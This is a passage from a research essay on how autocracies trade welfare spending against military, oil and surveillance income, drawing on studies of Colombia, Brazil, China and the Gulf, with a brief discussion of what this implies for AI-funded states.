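Nazi Germany used a method of this kind from the mid-1930s, when it began paying many arms manufacturers with bills from a company called Mefo. Banks could exchange these for cash at the central bank. The bills never appeared in the official budget, so Marzian and Trebesch had to include them to measure the build-up.

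Most researchers rely on military spending figures from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, which also tries to estimate secret spending. In *Defense Spending*, Balima, Bebee and colleagues (2026) warn that errors remain because governments keep military budgets confidential, and that the figures usually leave out the police. Leaving out the police matters a great deal in autocracies, where the main threat to the ruler may be at home. Coutts and colleagues note that interior ministries or state security services deal with terrorism in much of the Middle East, and that their budgets are hard to separate out. A ruler could close rural schools to pay for more secret police, and a comparison of education and military spending would miss the trade-off.

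The statistics are least informative about the regimes where state power seems most decoupled from citizens' welfare, because some of those countries are missing from the data. Eritrea keeps many of its citizens in national service for years and publishes no budget. It is one of 12 African countries that David and colleagues excluded, either for lack of data or because military spending was extremely low. North Korea isn't in the IMF's sample of 164 countries.

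### Do autocracies cut more?

Carter and Palmer (2015), in *Keeping the Schools Open While the Troops are Away*, test whether autocracies and democracies treat social spending differently during wars. They start from the idea that leaders spend money where it does most to keep them in power. Voters in a democracy who lose their schools during a war can punish the government at the next election, so cuts are risky. An autocrat depends on fewer people and can more safely take money from everyone else.

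Carter and Palmer's analysis covers all states from 1950 to 2001, but only wars between states. When they went to war, autocracies raised military spending and cut social spending by more than democracies did. After the war, they also cut military spending and raised social spending by more. *Regime type and interstate war finance* (Carter and Palmer, 2016) found that dictatorships also made deeper cuts in non-military spending as a whole. Neither kind of government relied much on tax rises or inflation, and there was little sign that democracies borrowed more.

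This is the best statistical evidence that autocracies find social spending easier to sacrifice. But a government that cuts school budgets during a war and restores them afterwards has not made its power independent of its people's welfare. The pattern fits both selectorate theory and the idea that autocrats still need a contented population once the fighting stops. The findings also rest on few cases, because wars between states have been rare since 1950, and they can't be applied directly to a twenty-year peacetime build-up.

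### Which dictatorships spend most on arms?

Dictatorships spend more on their militaries on average. Brauner (2014), which covers up to 112 countries from 1960 to 2000, found that democracies devoted a smaller share of GDP to the military, and that regime type influenced spending rather than the other way round. Blum (2020) estimated that, in countries that became democracies in the wave of transitions that began in the 1970s, democratisation lowered defence spending by about 10% in an ordinary regression and about 20% with instrumental variables. For a country that spends 3% of GDP on defence, that would free 0.3 to 0.6% of GDP for other uses.

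Autocracies spend more on their militaries partly because they face more external threats. They are nearly twice as likely as democracies to face a serious one, and democracies that do, such as Israel, spend as much on arms as autocracies in the same position. The difference is clear only among countries without such a threat, which suggests that autocracies also spend more partly because their rulers use the army for something besides defence.

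*The demand for military expenditure in authoritarian regimes* (Bove and Brauner, 2016) treats military spending as a tool for staying in power. Bove and Brauner studied 64 dictatorships from 1960 to 2000. They expected military regimes, which depend on officers, to spend the most, and personalist regimes, in which one person dominates both party and army, to spend the least. The data were consistent with this. A personalist ruler may fear a coup and prefer a weak army watched by a loyal guard or secret police, and much of the money spent on the guard or police may not count as military spending.

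Other political scientists think the type of autocracy matters less. Autocracies that allow fewer people to take part in politics, and those that have lasted longer, spend more on their armies. Once researchers account for these features, most of the differences between military, one-party and personalist regimes shrink. If so, an old, closed regime is more likely than a new one to arm at its people's expense, whatever its type.

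Higher military spending doesn't necessarily mean that people are worse off. Gulf monarchies spend very heavily on arms and still have low infant mortality, because they have a great deal of oil money.

### Regime type, state capacity and infant deaths

Infant mortality is a better measure of how people live than any budget figure, and many autocracies do well on it. In 1980, when China and India were about equally poor, roughly 50 of every 1,000 babies in China died before their first birthday, compared with about 115 in democratic India. Cuba has for decades had a far lower infant mortality rate than most countries with similar incomes.

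The political scientist Michael Ross argued in 2006 that earlier research had overstated the advantage of democracies because autocracies with good health records were often missing from the data. Suppose six of ten autocracies publish their figures and average 90 infant deaths per 1,000 births, while the other four have better hospitals, publish nothing and average 30. The true average is 66, but a researcher with only the published figures would calculate 90. If democracies average 65, the gap would appear to be 25 deaths per 1,000 births instead of one.

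When Ross corrected for this and other flaws, democracy had little or no effect on infant and child mortality. Democracies spent more on health and education, but the benefits seemed to go mainly to middle- and high-income people.

Later research has been more favourable to democracy. John Gerring and colleagues found that a country's current level of democracy did little to predict its infant mortality, but that countries with a long history of democracy had lower rates. The economist Masayuki Kudamatsu compared children born to the same mothers before and after democratisation in 28 African countries, so a change in which women were having children can't explain his results. Infant deaths fell by 12 per 1,000 births, or about 12%. Democracy seems to help, at least in some places and over time, but the differences among autocracies are still very large.

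State capacity explains some of those differences. Jonathan Hanson, who helped build the capacity scores for 1960 to 2015, found that democracy and capacity partly substitute for each other. Democracy was associated with larger gains in infant survival and school enrolment where capacity was low, and capacity was associated with larger gains where there was little democracy. Many well-organised autocracies have sent nurses to every village.

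This is evidence that building a strong autocratic state doesn't usually lead to decoupling. But vaccines and rehydration salts save babies cheaply, often with foreign donors' help, so infant mortality may be the measure on which autocracies look best, and adults with conditions such as high blood pressure may still go untreated. Thomas Bollyky and colleagues found in 2019 that experience of democracy mattered more for deaths from causes such as heart disease and road injuries, which attract little aid.

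Elite competition may also help explain why some autocracies perform better than others. Timothy Besley and Masayuki Kudamatsu found that the most successful autocracies replaced their leaders more often. They suggest that autocracy works better when the people who keep a ruler in power can remove a bad one without losing their own positions. This applies the W/S reasoning of selectorate theory to outcomes, and it implies that a ruler who no longer depends on an inner circle would be less likely to provide for the population.

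### What budgets leave out

Filmer and Pritchett found only a loose link between social spending and people's health. Health can worsen without spending cuts, as it did in Nazi Germany. Non-military spending there did not fall as a share of GDP during rearmament, so Marzian and Trebesch count it among governments that did not cut other spending to pay for their militaries. Germans' health still suffered, since much of the harm came through food imports rather than the budget. In Chile, Augusto Pinochet's government reduced public health spending but directed food and medical care to poor mothers and babies, and infant mortality fell from about 65 per 1,000 births in 1974 to about 20 in 1984.

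Many of the worst things a state can do to its people don't appear in a health budget. The Soviet and Chinese governments caused famines by taking grain from villages. Conscription can take a father's labour from a farm for years while the government records only his small wage. A study of spending might therefore find no crowding out of health or education even where people were starving.

National totals also don't show who gets the money. A government could close 200 village clinics and build a hospital for officials in the capital without changing its total health spending. Most of these studies also follow countries for only a few years after a build-up begins. That may be long enough to detect an epidemic caused by a missed vaccination campaign, but it is too short to measure the earnings a child who leaves school at ten will lose over the next fifty years.

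Studies also rarely measure state power alongside welfare. The IMF comes closest. It reports that an index of national capability rises by about 7% within three years of the start of a military spending boom. The index combines military spending and personnel with energy use, industrial capacity and population. Because it includes military spending, a boom raises it almost by definition, even if the money buys weapons that don't work.

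## Natural experiments with money that does not come from taxpayers

Economists struggle to tell how military and health spending affect each other because governments set both budgets together. But mayors in Colombia and Brazil have no control over the world price of oil. When the price jumps, places with oil receive far more money than similar places without it, and none of it comes from taxing their residents. Foreign aid and grants from a central government arrive in much the same way. Such income is the closest existing test of what a state does when it needs its taxpayers less. It tests only one of the four dependencies, because a ruler with oil money still needs soldiers, officials and a capital city free of unrest.

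The resource curse is the tendency of countries rich in oil, gas or minerals to end up worse governed, more violent or poorer than they would otherwise have been. *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (Ross, 2013), a review of the research, found robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian regimes last longer, increases some types of corruption, and under certain conditions helps start violent conflicts in poorer countries. These findings concern regimes and provide little direct evidence about how people live.

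### Taxes and oil money in Colombia

*Sources of Revenue and Government Performance* (Martínez, 2016) compared what 969 Colombian municipalities bought with local property taxes and with oil royalties between 2005 and 2011. The royalties are a share of the oil's value that the central government passes on to the places that produce the oil.

The property tax depends on the official value of each house and plot. A national agency updates these values every eleven or twelve years on average, and mostly decides itself when to update each municipality. An update raised property tax revenue by about 25%, regardless of how good the mayor was.

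For the royalties, Martínez used difference-in-differences, a method that compares how much two groups changed over the same period. Suppose that while the oil price rises, school enrolment goes from 80% to 86% in an oil town and from 85% to 90% in a town without oil. The oil town gained 6 points and the other town gained 5, so the estimated effect of the oil money is 1 point. The method assumes that both towns would have changed equally if the price had stayed the same. That is fairly plausible here, because the price rose until 2008, crashed in 2009 and then recovered. Any other cause would have to rise and fall at the same times, and have the largest effect where there was most oil.

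An extra 10,000 pesos (about $4) per person in property tax raised school enrolment by 1.4% and improved a water quality score by 14%. The same amount in royalties had almost no effect on either, even though the law required municipalities to spend at least 75% of royalties on education, health, water and sanitation until they met certain targets. Most municipalities had not yet met most of those targets. Neither property tax nor royalties reduced infant mortality.

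Some of the oil money seems to have been stolen or misused. When royalties rose, a national watchdog was more likely to prosecute mayors and senior officials, find them guilty and remove them. The final version of the research, *Natural Resource Rents, Local Taxes, and Government Performance* (Martinez, 2025), finds that higher tax revenue made prosecution of the mayor less likely.

Revisions of property values improved services in oil municipalities about as much as elsewhere, so bad management does not seem to explain the gap. Services in the oil municipalities had not improved after seven years, so the royalties were probably not just paying for big projects that take years to finish. Martínez also found that the gap could not be explained by differences in how quickly municipalities spent the two kinds of money, which might arise if mayors hesitated to hire teachers with money that could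 vanish when the oil price falls.

In 2012 Colombia changed how it shared out royalties. *Spreading Jam Across the National Toast* (Álvarez, Castañeda and Hofstetter Gascón, 2025) reports that municipalities that lost royalties worked harder to collect taxes, though not enough to make up the loss. Those that gained royalties collected less tax, so their total income did not change. The theory of dependence predicts this behaviour. However, other economists found that the reform reduced poverty and improved household incomes, housing, health and education, most likely because of state capacity. Oil money can therefore help people where the government receiving it can use it well.

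### Missing money in Brazil

Caselli and Michaels (2013), in *Do oil windfalls improve living standards?*, studied Brazilian coastal towns that receive royalties because an offshore oilfield lies opposite them. The rigs are many miles out at sea and are supplied by ships from a few large ports, so the towns contribute little to production. In 1970, before the discoveries, the towns had about the same schooling, literacy, housing and water supply as other coastal areas with similar geography. The researchers compared 31 areas that had offshore oil with 156 that had none.

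The towns reported spending about 18% of each extra real of oil revenue on housing and urban development, 14% on education, 13% on transport, 10% on health and 5% on payments to households. But most of the expected improvements did not appear. There was no clear increase in hospitals or clinics, the paved road network was if anything shorter, and more people lived in favelas. The best results were in education, where each extra million reais of revenue was associated with about three more teachers and two more classrooms five years later, although this result disappeared in another version of the analysis.

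If the towns had handed out the oil money in equal shares, each real per person would have raised average income by a real. Average household income did not measurably rise, and the poorest fifth gained only about ten centavos for each real. Caselli and Michaels call the shortfall "missing money" and think that mayors and their associates took much of it for themselves or used it to win votes. Their evidence is circumstantial. In 2008, for example, senior officials in Campos dos Goytacazes, the country's largest oil producer, were accused of diverting the equivalent of $140 million.

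Two very oil-rich areas account for much of the result, and without them the estimates become very imprecise, but Caselli and Michaels got similar results from a larger sample that included towns with onshore oil. The study is still a reason for caution about the cross-country budget statistics, because a researcher who looked only at these towns' accounts would conclude that oil had been good for public health.

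Windfalls sometimes benefit citizens. Stephan Litschig found that federal grants to Brazilian municipalities increased both education spending and schooling. Lucie Gadenne, however, found that Brazilian municipalities improved their school buildings after they modernised their tax collection, but not when they received larger transfers.

### Do people watch their own money more closely?

One explanation for the difference between tax money and oil money is that people watch money more closely when they have handed it over themselves. Another is that they don't know how much oil money there is. In a 2004 survey in Campos dos Goytacazes, 66% of respondents underestimated the town's oil revenue.

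Paler (2013), *Keeping the Public Purse*, tested the first explanation with 1,863 randomly chosen adults in Blora, an Indonesian district that lives mostly on central government grants and also receives oil and gas money. Canvassers visited them in the months before the 2010 election for district head. They asked some to pay a simulated tax to the district government and stressed how much of its budget came from taxes. The others paid nothing, and the canvassers stressed how much came from windfalls. Paler designed the visits to give both groups the same amount of information about the budget.

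People in the tax group were 5 percentage points more likely to be willing to monitor the budget and 6 points more likely to use a campaign postcard to express dissatisfaction with the district head. They were no more likely to take part in politics generally. The tax seems to have worked by making people feel that the budget belonged to them. According to FORRT's database of repeated studies, other researchers re-ran the data and code for *Keeping the Public Purse* and reproduced seven of eight claims.

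These effects are modest, but they come from a pretend tax that people paid once, so years of real taxation might do more. Paler also told some people in both groups how the district spent its money. This increased the share who thought the government was doing worse than they had believed by 44 percentage points, with about the same effect in each group. People who heard about windfalls were less inclined to look for waste, but just as unhappy when they learned about it. If that holds more widely, publishing how oil money is spent could replace some of the scrutiny that taxation would have produced, at least where citizens can vote and newspapers can print the figures.

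### Aid and money from relatives abroad

Aid usually comes with more conditions than oil money, which may be why health budgets in Africa held up better where donors gave more. In Aceh, an Indonesian province recovering from civil war, each village's aid depended on cutoffs in its population and in how badly the war had hit it, so some villages got much more than nearly identical ones. Paler (2012), in *How Revenue and Information Shape Citizen Political Behavior*, found that former fighters took more of the money where they were strong and on bad terms with civilians. But civilians in those villages did not benefit less from the larger grants.

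Remittances, the money that migrants send home, go to families and reach the treasury only indirectly. They can still weaken a government's reasons to provide services. A family that can pay a private doctor complains less about the public clinic, so the government can spend less on the clinic and use the money elsewhere. But that family has more time and money for politics, if taking part is safe.

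Political scientists compared remittances with government spending in 105 developing countries from 1985 to 2008. In the most autocratic countries, a 10% rise in remittances per person was followed by falls of about 0.4% in both education and health spending per person and a rise of about 1% in military spending. In the most democratic countries, the same rise was followed by increases of 0.6% in education spending and 0.4% in health spending, while military spending did not clearly change. On these figures, a doubling of remittances in one of the most autocratic countries would cut education spending by about 3% in the first year and raise military spending by about 7%.

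The researchers compared each country with itself over time and got similar results with instrumental variables. The causation could run the other way, since families may send more money home because the government has let clinics decay. Surveys in 22 Latin American countries fit the political explanation. In the least competitive political systems, people who received remittances were less likely to protest than other people and more likely to have paid a bribe for health care. In the most competitive systems, recipients were more likely to protest.

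### Does oil keep autocrats in power?

The political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo challenged the idea of a political resource curse in 2011. They argued that earlier researchers had compared countries that differed in many ways besides oil, and that weak autocratic governments might pump more oil because they had few other sources of revenue. Using data from 1800 to 2006, they tested whether each country became less democratic as its own resource income grew, and found no such tendency. They judged that at most eight of 53 countries that relied heavily on natural resources might have suffered a curse.

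Andersen and Ross (2014) used the same data and models in *The Big Oil Change*. They agreed with this result for the years up to the 1970s but found a strong resource curse from about 1980. From 1940 to 1980, autocracies with and without significant oil became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, autocracies without significant oil did so more than twice as often as those with it, and about five times as often when only the larger producers were counted as oil states. Andersen and Ross also objected that Haber and Menaldo had looked only at resource-rich countries. Most of these did become more democratic, but countries without oil became even more democratic.

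They argue that the difference was who got the money. Until the late 1960s, a handful of foreign companies controlled most oil production outside the West and kept most of the profits. In the 1970s, governments seized the companies' assets or forced better terms on them, and oil began to fund the state. This explanation is plausible, and the result holds for any break year between 1982 and 1990. But much else affected autocracies in the 1980s, including the weakening of the Soviet Union, and many oil states are neighbours in the Middle East. I would claim only that oil income in government hands has probably helped autocrats survive.

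### Norway and the Gulf monarchies

Survival in office is only one of the conditions for decoupling, and some states with enormous oil income have looked after their citizens well. Norway was already a rich democracy with competent tax offices when it found its first big oilfield in 1969. It has kept taxes high, at around 40% of GDP, and puts its oil revenue into a fund worth about $2 trillion, from which governments aim to spend only about 3% a year. The government therefore still needs its taxpayers, and even if it didn't, voters would remove a government that neglected hospitals.

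The Gulf monarchies are a harder test for the theory, since their rulers neither face free elections nor tax their citizens' wages. Oman began exporting oil in 1967, under a sultan who spent little of the money on his subjects. In 1970 the country had only three schools, and rebels held much of its southern province, Dhofar. That year the sultan's son Qaboos overthrew him and began using the oil revenue to build schools, clinics and roads, including in Dhofar. In 2010 the United Nations Development Programme ranked Oman first among 135 countries for its progress in health, education and income since 1970. Oil paid for this, but the rebellion probably explains much of the speed. Saudi Arabia's king had a similar reason to spend in 2011. Revolts were toppling other Arab rulers, and he promised about $130 billion for housing, wages and jobs, including 60,000 jobs in the interior ministry.

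Gulf rulers have had so much oil money per citizen that they could pay for both weapons and their citizens' acceptance of their rule. They have been much less generous to migrant workers, who make up nearly nine-tenths of the population in Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. These economies depend on migrants' labour, but employers can replace them and the state can deport them, so their discontent poses little threat to the rulers.

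Oil made Equatorial Guinea one of the richest countries in Africa per head in the 2000s, yet about one child in fourteen still dies before the age of five. The family and associates of Teodoro Obiang, who seized power in 1979, kept much of the oil income.

### What carries over to AI

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine compare AI with oil in warning of an "intelligence curse", and part of the comparison is sound. The Colombian and Indonesian evidence suggests that a government that relied on payments from a few AI companies would put less effort into taxing everyone else, and that people would watch its spending less closely. In Andersen and Ross's history, these effects depend on the state getting hold of the money. A country whose people pay a foreign company for AI would gain little revenue, like the oil producers of the 1950s, and its tax base might shrink.

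The local experiments are a poor guide to how far a national ruler might go. Colombian municipalities get on average 63% of their revenue from the central government. Royalties made up only about a quarter of revenue in the municipalities that received them, so these governments still needed other money. A national agency can remove a corrupt mayor, whereas a dictator answers to nobody above. A dictator can also steal more than any mayor, but has more to lose from a revolt. Municipalities have no armies, so studying them can't show whether neglect goes together with growing state power.

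A bigger difference between oil and AI is their effect on other people's work. Oil employs few people, but it leaves other jobs in place, and Caselli and Michaels found that offshore production barely affected the rest of the local economy. Shopkeepers and dockers in an oil state can still close their shops or go on strike. AI income might come from doing work that people are now paid for, which would cut wages and make strikes less effective while raising state revenue. The comparison with oil therefore probably understates the danger in this respect, but it may overstate it in another, because AI might make clinics cheaper to run and an oil boom does not.

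Gulf rulers, some of whom are now investing oil money in AI, have kept paying for hospitals and public jobs partly because they feared unrest. If AI made unrest easier to prevent by other means, that reason would weaken too.

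## Chinese counties: what surveillance did to welfare spending

Since the late 1990s, China's police have been building a surveillance system that helps officials find the people most likely to organise protests, which might make it a cheaper way to prevent unrest than public benefits. The system reached some counties before others, so the political scientist Xu Xu compared their budgets in *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2021). He found that counties with the system spent more on policing and less on welfare than they otherwise would have. The study is the most direct evidence that a technology of control can replace welfare, but its welfare data cover only two years.

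### Why a ruler who knows less may pay more

In Xu's theory, people in a dictatorship hide what they think. A few opponents are radicals, who are the most likely to organise a protest. Their support would be very expensive to buy. Many more are moderates, who might join a protest if they were unhappy enough. A protest succeeds only if both groups take part.

A ruler who can't tell radicals from moderates has few good options. Mass arrests damage the economy and anger people who had stayed quiet. Paying off suspected troublemakers one by one is expensive and makes their neighbours resentful, and either side can break the bargain later. Pensions, clinics and farm support won't win over the radicals, but they keep moderates from joining protests, and the ruler doesn't have to identify who belongs to which group. Better information lets the ruler arrest the radicals and stop spending on welfare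 for everyone else.

Some invented numbers show how the choice can flip. Suppose a town has 1,000 discontented people, 10 of them radicals, and a protest will fail if the police arrest six of the radicals. Each arrest costs 20,000 yuan. A clinic that would keep the moderates at home costs 5 million. The cost of preventing the protest by arrests is:

(6 ÷ share of arrests that catch a radical) × 20,000 yuan

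If police arrest people at random, 1% of those arrested are radicals, so catching six radicals takes 600 arrests and costs 12 million yuan. The clinic costs 5 million, so the ruler builds it instead. If surveillance raises the share to 50%, catching six takes 12 arrests and costs 240,000 yuan, and the town doesn't get its clinic. Arrests become cheaper than the clinic once the share passes 2.4%, so even quite inaccurate surveillance could change the ruler's mind.

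Xu limits the theory to stable dictatorships without large oil revenues, so it doesn't cover the Gulf monarchies.

### How the system spread

The Ministry of Public Security proposed the police system, called the Golden Shield, in 1998. Its first phase gave local police linked databases of residents' photographs, addresses and households, along with a list of people to watch. ID scanners in hotels, internet cafés, stations and airports fed into the system, and software searched websites for sensitive words. A local official in Sichuan told Xu that when a blacklisted petitioner (someone who takes complaints to higher authorities) booked a ticket to Beijing, the system alerted the local police, who sent officers to stop the journey.

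In 2006 the ministry gave awards to about 40 prefectures, the level of government above counties, for completing this phase. Xu inferred from the awards that these prefectures had finished by 2005 and that the other 280 or so had not. He then compared spending in about 2,860 counties from 1994 to 2007 using difference-in-differences, the method used in the study of Colombian oil royalties.

The next phase, the 3111 Initiative, put street cameras in about 660 pilot counties in three waves that took effect in 2008, 2010 and 2012. The ministry spread the pilots fairly evenly across the provinces because it wanted to show the cameras to other counties. Earlier political arrests did not predict which counties it chose. Xu measured repression in this phase using a US congressional commission's records of 4,531 political detentions between 2006 and 2017.

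Chinese counties resemble small autocracies in some ways. Their leaders' careers depend on keeping order, and the leaders decide how to divide a limited budget among police, schools, health and welfare. But their superiors appoint them, and a protest in one county won't bring down the regime.

### What changed

| Outcome | Surveillance phase | Difference from other counties |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on police, prosecutors and courts | Databases | 3.6% to 11.6% higher (29 million yuan in a separate estimate) |
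| Welfare spending | Databases | 31 million yuan lower |
| Agriculture spending | Databases | 10 million yuan lower |
| Education spending | Databases | No clear difference |
| Political arrests | Cameras | About 0.1 more a year, against an average of 0.13 |
| Hospital beds | Cameras | 2.4% lower |
| Grain harvest | Cameras | About 5% lower |
| School pupils, welfare centres and their beds | Cameras | No clear difference |

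The higher figure for security spending comes from comparing how much spending changed in each group of counties, and the lower one from comparing counties that had spent similar amounts the year before. Under standard assumptions, the true effect should lie between the two. A third method, which gave more weight to counties with similar earlier trends, put the increase at 6.9%.

The average county has about 500,000 residents, so 31 million yuan is about 60 yuan per person, or roughly $8 at the time. The welfare budget paid for subsistence allowances, pensions, and medical and unemployment insurance. A loss of that size would matter to a family living on an allowance, but most residents might not notice it.

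These reductions are relative to similar counties without the system. If two similar counties each spent 100 million yuan on welfare in 2005, and the one without the system spent 180 million in 2007, Xu's estimate implies that the one with it would have spent 149 million. Welfare spending in the county with surveillance would still have grown by almost half, and its residents would have had no obvious reason to complain.

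Recorded arrests rose by 0.095 per county per year, which is large relative to the average of 0.13 but amounts to only about one extra arrest per county every ten years. Xu describes the increase as almost a doubling, though it is closer to three-quarters. Many of the records come from human rights groups, which surely miss many cases. The increase remained when Xu left out Tibet, Xinjiang and Beijing, where political arrests are most common, but in that sample the more cautious method cut it to 0.04 a year.

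### Did policing replace welfare or use up its money?

Counties could have cut welfare spending simply to pay for more policing. Xu rejects this explanation because spending on welfare, education and agriculture together fell by about 60% more than security spending rose. However, that total includes the fall in education spending, which could easily be due to chance. Without it, the gap is about 40%. The individual estimates are also imprecise, and the true difference in welfare spending could plausibly be anywhere from 8 million to 54 million yuan. The data therefore can't rule out the budget explanation.

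Xu's equations hold each county's total spending constant, so if welfare and agriculture lost more than the police gained, the difference must have gone elsewhere in the budget. Xu suggests that officials who save on welfare can spend more on large development projects, which help them win promotion.

AI's likely effect depends on why welfare shrank. If it shrank because surveillance was expensive, cheaper surveillance through AI should leave more money for welfare. But if officials stopped buying people's acquiescence because they could find the radicals, cheaper surveillance should reduce welfare further.

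Xu says the central government mostly paid for the Golden Shield, so its cost shouldn't appear in county budgets. But ChinaFile's *Budgeting for Surveillance* reports that local governments are largely responsible for buying and building surveillance systems in China. If counties paid for more of the Golden Shield than Xu assumed, the budget explanation is more likely.

Security spending is also an imperfect measure of repression, because police solve crimes as well as arrest activists. Ma, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an eye on the villain*, found that crime fell more steeply between 2014 and 2019 in Chinese cities with denser camera networks. *The heterogeneous impact of public security cameras on safety perceptions in cities* reports that residents also felt safer where governments spent more on cameras. Safer streets improve welfare, but comparisons of welfare budgets don't capture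 this gain. They may also help keep people content, which would make surveillance partly a form of co-optation.

### How far to trust the comparison

The spending data end in 2007, only two years after the first phase was completed. That year, China extended its minimum living allowance to the whole countryside, with central subsidies going mainly to poorer regions. If the prefectures that won awards were richer and more urban than the rest, their welfare spending would have grown more slowly even without surveillance. Xu controls for total spending, population and urbanisation, which reduces this problem but may not remove it. Governments also began sorting their spending into new budget categories in 2007, the year when most of the gap in security spending appeared.

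The awards don't reliably show which prefectures had the system. Some prefectures may have finished on time without winning an award, which would make the estimates too small. The ministry may also have favoured well-run police forces whose budgets were about to grow, which would make the estimated rise in security spending too large.

Xu's graphs show that the two groups followed similar paths beforehand for security spending and arrests, which supports the assumption behind difference-in-differences, but they don't show this for welfare. The welfare estimate also uses 19,755 yearly county records, compared with 34,757 for the main security estimate, because many figures are missing. Chiu, Lan and colleagues re-examined 49 political science studies with similar designs in *Causal Panel Analysis under Parallel Trends* (2023). Many had too little data for firm conclusions once the researchers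 allowed for effects that vary between places and trends that are not quite parallel.

The crop results are the hardest to interpret. Xu treats harvests as a sign of government support for farming, and argues that city cameras can't have made rural services more efficient, so a smaller harvest must reflect neglect. But pilot counties may have been building on farmland faster than others, which would also shrink the harvest. The fall in hospital beds is better evidence because beds affect people's health directly, but the fall is small and only just statistically significant.

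By 2017 pilot counties were arresting no more people than the others. Xu suggests that the police may already have arrested most dissidents, or that people had learned to hide. Cameras had also spread well beyond the pilot counties by then. A newer programme, Sharp Eyes, was extending them into the countryside, and the central government gave it 3.1 billion yuan from 2015 to the end of 2017, according to ChinaFile. If the comparison counties had similar systems by 2017, the gap would have closed even while surveillance was still leading to arrests everywhere.

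The technology is also old. Xu links welfare budgets to a phase of surveillance that used databases, ID scanners and keyword searches, before the police added facial recognition. Searches turned up no study from 2025 or 2026 that measures how AI itself affects welfare spending. The closest evidence on AI is about unrest.

### Facial recognition and unrest

Xu's theory only works if surveillance prevents protests. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) tested this using 9,267 news reports of protests, demands and threats in China from 2014 to 2020. They matched these with government purchasing records, including 28,023 contracts between security agencies and facial-recognition firms.

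When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation), police purchases of facial recognition rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Purchases of high-resolution cameras rose by about 0.4. Purchases had risen only slightly before the unrest, so the police seem to have been reacting to it.

Something else, such as a local economic crisis, might have caused both the unrest and the purchases, so the researchers used weather as an instrument. A thunderstorm can keep people off the streets on a day when protests are breaking out elsewhere in China, and it gives the police no other obvious reason to buy software. Using only the unrest explained by weather, the researchers estimated a larger effect of 0.35 to 0.38. That figure depends partly on how their procedure randomly splits the data, and the median across 100 splits was 0.24, close to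 the simpler estimate.

They used weather again to test whether the technology worked. Weather that usually leads to protests had about a quarter less effect in prefectures where the police had one standard deviation more facial recognition, and less than half the effect where they had also bought many cameras. Cameras alone made no difference. Neither did AI bought by hospitals, schools and other non-security bodies, which suggests that the effect came from policing rather than better-run local government.

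The estimate for facial recognition alone is imprecise, and in the simplest version it isn't statistically significant by the usual standard. Police who buy facial recognition may also become better at keeping protests out of the news, which would reduce reports of unrest without reducing unrest. Censors probably don't treat protests, demands and threats alike, but the researchers got similar results for all three, so censorship is less likely to explain everything. They don't claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

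The purchases also strengthened the industry. Within two years of winning its first security contract in a place with recent unrest, a firm had produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, nearly half as many as the average firm had produced before its first contract. About five of the ten were for commercial customers. Firms with such contracts were 3 to 4 percentage points more likely to start exporting than firms whose first contract came from another part of government. Access to police data, such as video from street cameras, probably helped them train their software.

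Facial recognition may help decouple state power from citizens' welfare by reducing the economic losses that deter tax-dependent rulers from repression. It seems to have suppressed some unrest while helping a high-technology industry grow. But the study covers one industry and can't show whether the money and engineers would have produced more elsewhere. Police forces that bought the software also hired fewer officers a year later, which may make the state less dependent on people to enforce its orders.

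Beraja and colleagues did not measure welfare spending. Local officials who bought facial recognition after a protest might also have paid the protesters' overdue wages. Someone could test whether Xu's theory applies to AI by matching Beraja and colleagues' records of facial recognition purchases with recent county budgets.

### Selling surveillance abroad

Other governments can buy these tools without developing them. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,636 international deals for surveillance AI between 2008 and 2021. Among the world's 100 largest economies, China made 238 deals with 83 countries and the United States made 211 deals with 57.

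China sells surveillance AI to all kinds of governments, but it is the only advanced technology in the study that China sells disproportionately to autocracies and weak democracies. Compared with its trade in other advanced technologies, China was 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to these countries than to mature democracies. American exports were not skewed this way. Autocracies and weak democracies were also more likely to buy Chinese surveillance AI in years when they had more unrest, and their elections tended to become less fair around the same time. Mature democracies did not buy more after unrest.

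The pattern suggests that many governments see surveillance as a response to protest. It doesn't show that the systems worked or that the governments that bought them spent less on their people. The data come mostly from company announcements, and prices are known for only about 5% of the deals. A poor state may also lack the trained police and reliable population records that made the Golden Shield useful.

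### How people respond to being watched

A ruler who replaces welfare with surveillance depends on people tolerating it, and they may tolerate digital surveillance more readily than the informers of older dictatorships. In an experiment with college students in two regions of China, Xu (2023) told some of them about digital surveillance and others about surveillance by people. Both discouraged them from taking part in politics, but digital surveillance did less damage to their trust in one another and to their view of the regime. Xu argues that people find digital surveillance less offensive because no person intrudes on their private life.

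Surveillance's effect on behaviour may not last. In *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?* (2026), Dakeng Chen and Jing Vivian Zhan compared two national surveys with the timing of two Chinese pilot projects. Compliance rose significantly when surveillance was new, then weakened as people got used to it and reassessed the risk of breaking rules. Even stronger surveillance could not keep compliance at its first peak. If protest follows the same pattern, officials who cut welfare growth might later have to restore it. But the study concerns everyday compliance, and people who become careless about minor rules may still be afraid to organise a protest.

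People also object more to phone surveillance than to cameras. Chen and Zhan (2025), in *When Does Surveillance Trigger Resistance?*, surveyed 2,133 Chinese internet users in the spring of 2023. On a scale from 1 (strongly oppose) to 4 (strongly support), cameras scored about 3.35 in public places and 3.3 in residential areas. Tracking phones' locations scored about 2.7 and monitoring phone activity about 2.2, which is closer to "oppose" than to "support".

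Before answering, all respondents read about the benefits of surveillance, and some also read that the state used it to monitor citizens, repress dissent, or both. One real example was officials using pandemic health codes to stop people from withdrawing their own money from banks. Reading about both monitoring and repression lowered support by 0.12 points for public cameras and by 0.27 for location tracking. *Knowing Is Disturbing*, which combined a survey experiment with 50 interviews in China, found that learning about digital control slightly increased negative emotions and greatly reduced positive ones. Both results give a government a reason to hide its methods.

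"Resistance" overstates what the survey measured. The respondents were mostly under 40, they answered anonymously, and ticking "oppose" carried little risk. Even after reading about monitoring and repression, most supported street cameras. The surveys show the limits of Chinese citizens' approval, but not whether anyone would protest if those limits were crossed.

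## Present-day states that are arming and adopting AI

Russia, China and Saudi Arabia are autocracies that spend heavily on weapons and are trying to build up AI. Their rulers need citizens for different things. Russia's government is short of soldiers, China's gets most of its revenue from its people's work, and Saudi Arabia's gets most of its revenue from oil. Their records since 2022 give some idea of which kinds of dependence on citizens still protect them, although four years is a short time for testing long-run trends.

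### Russia

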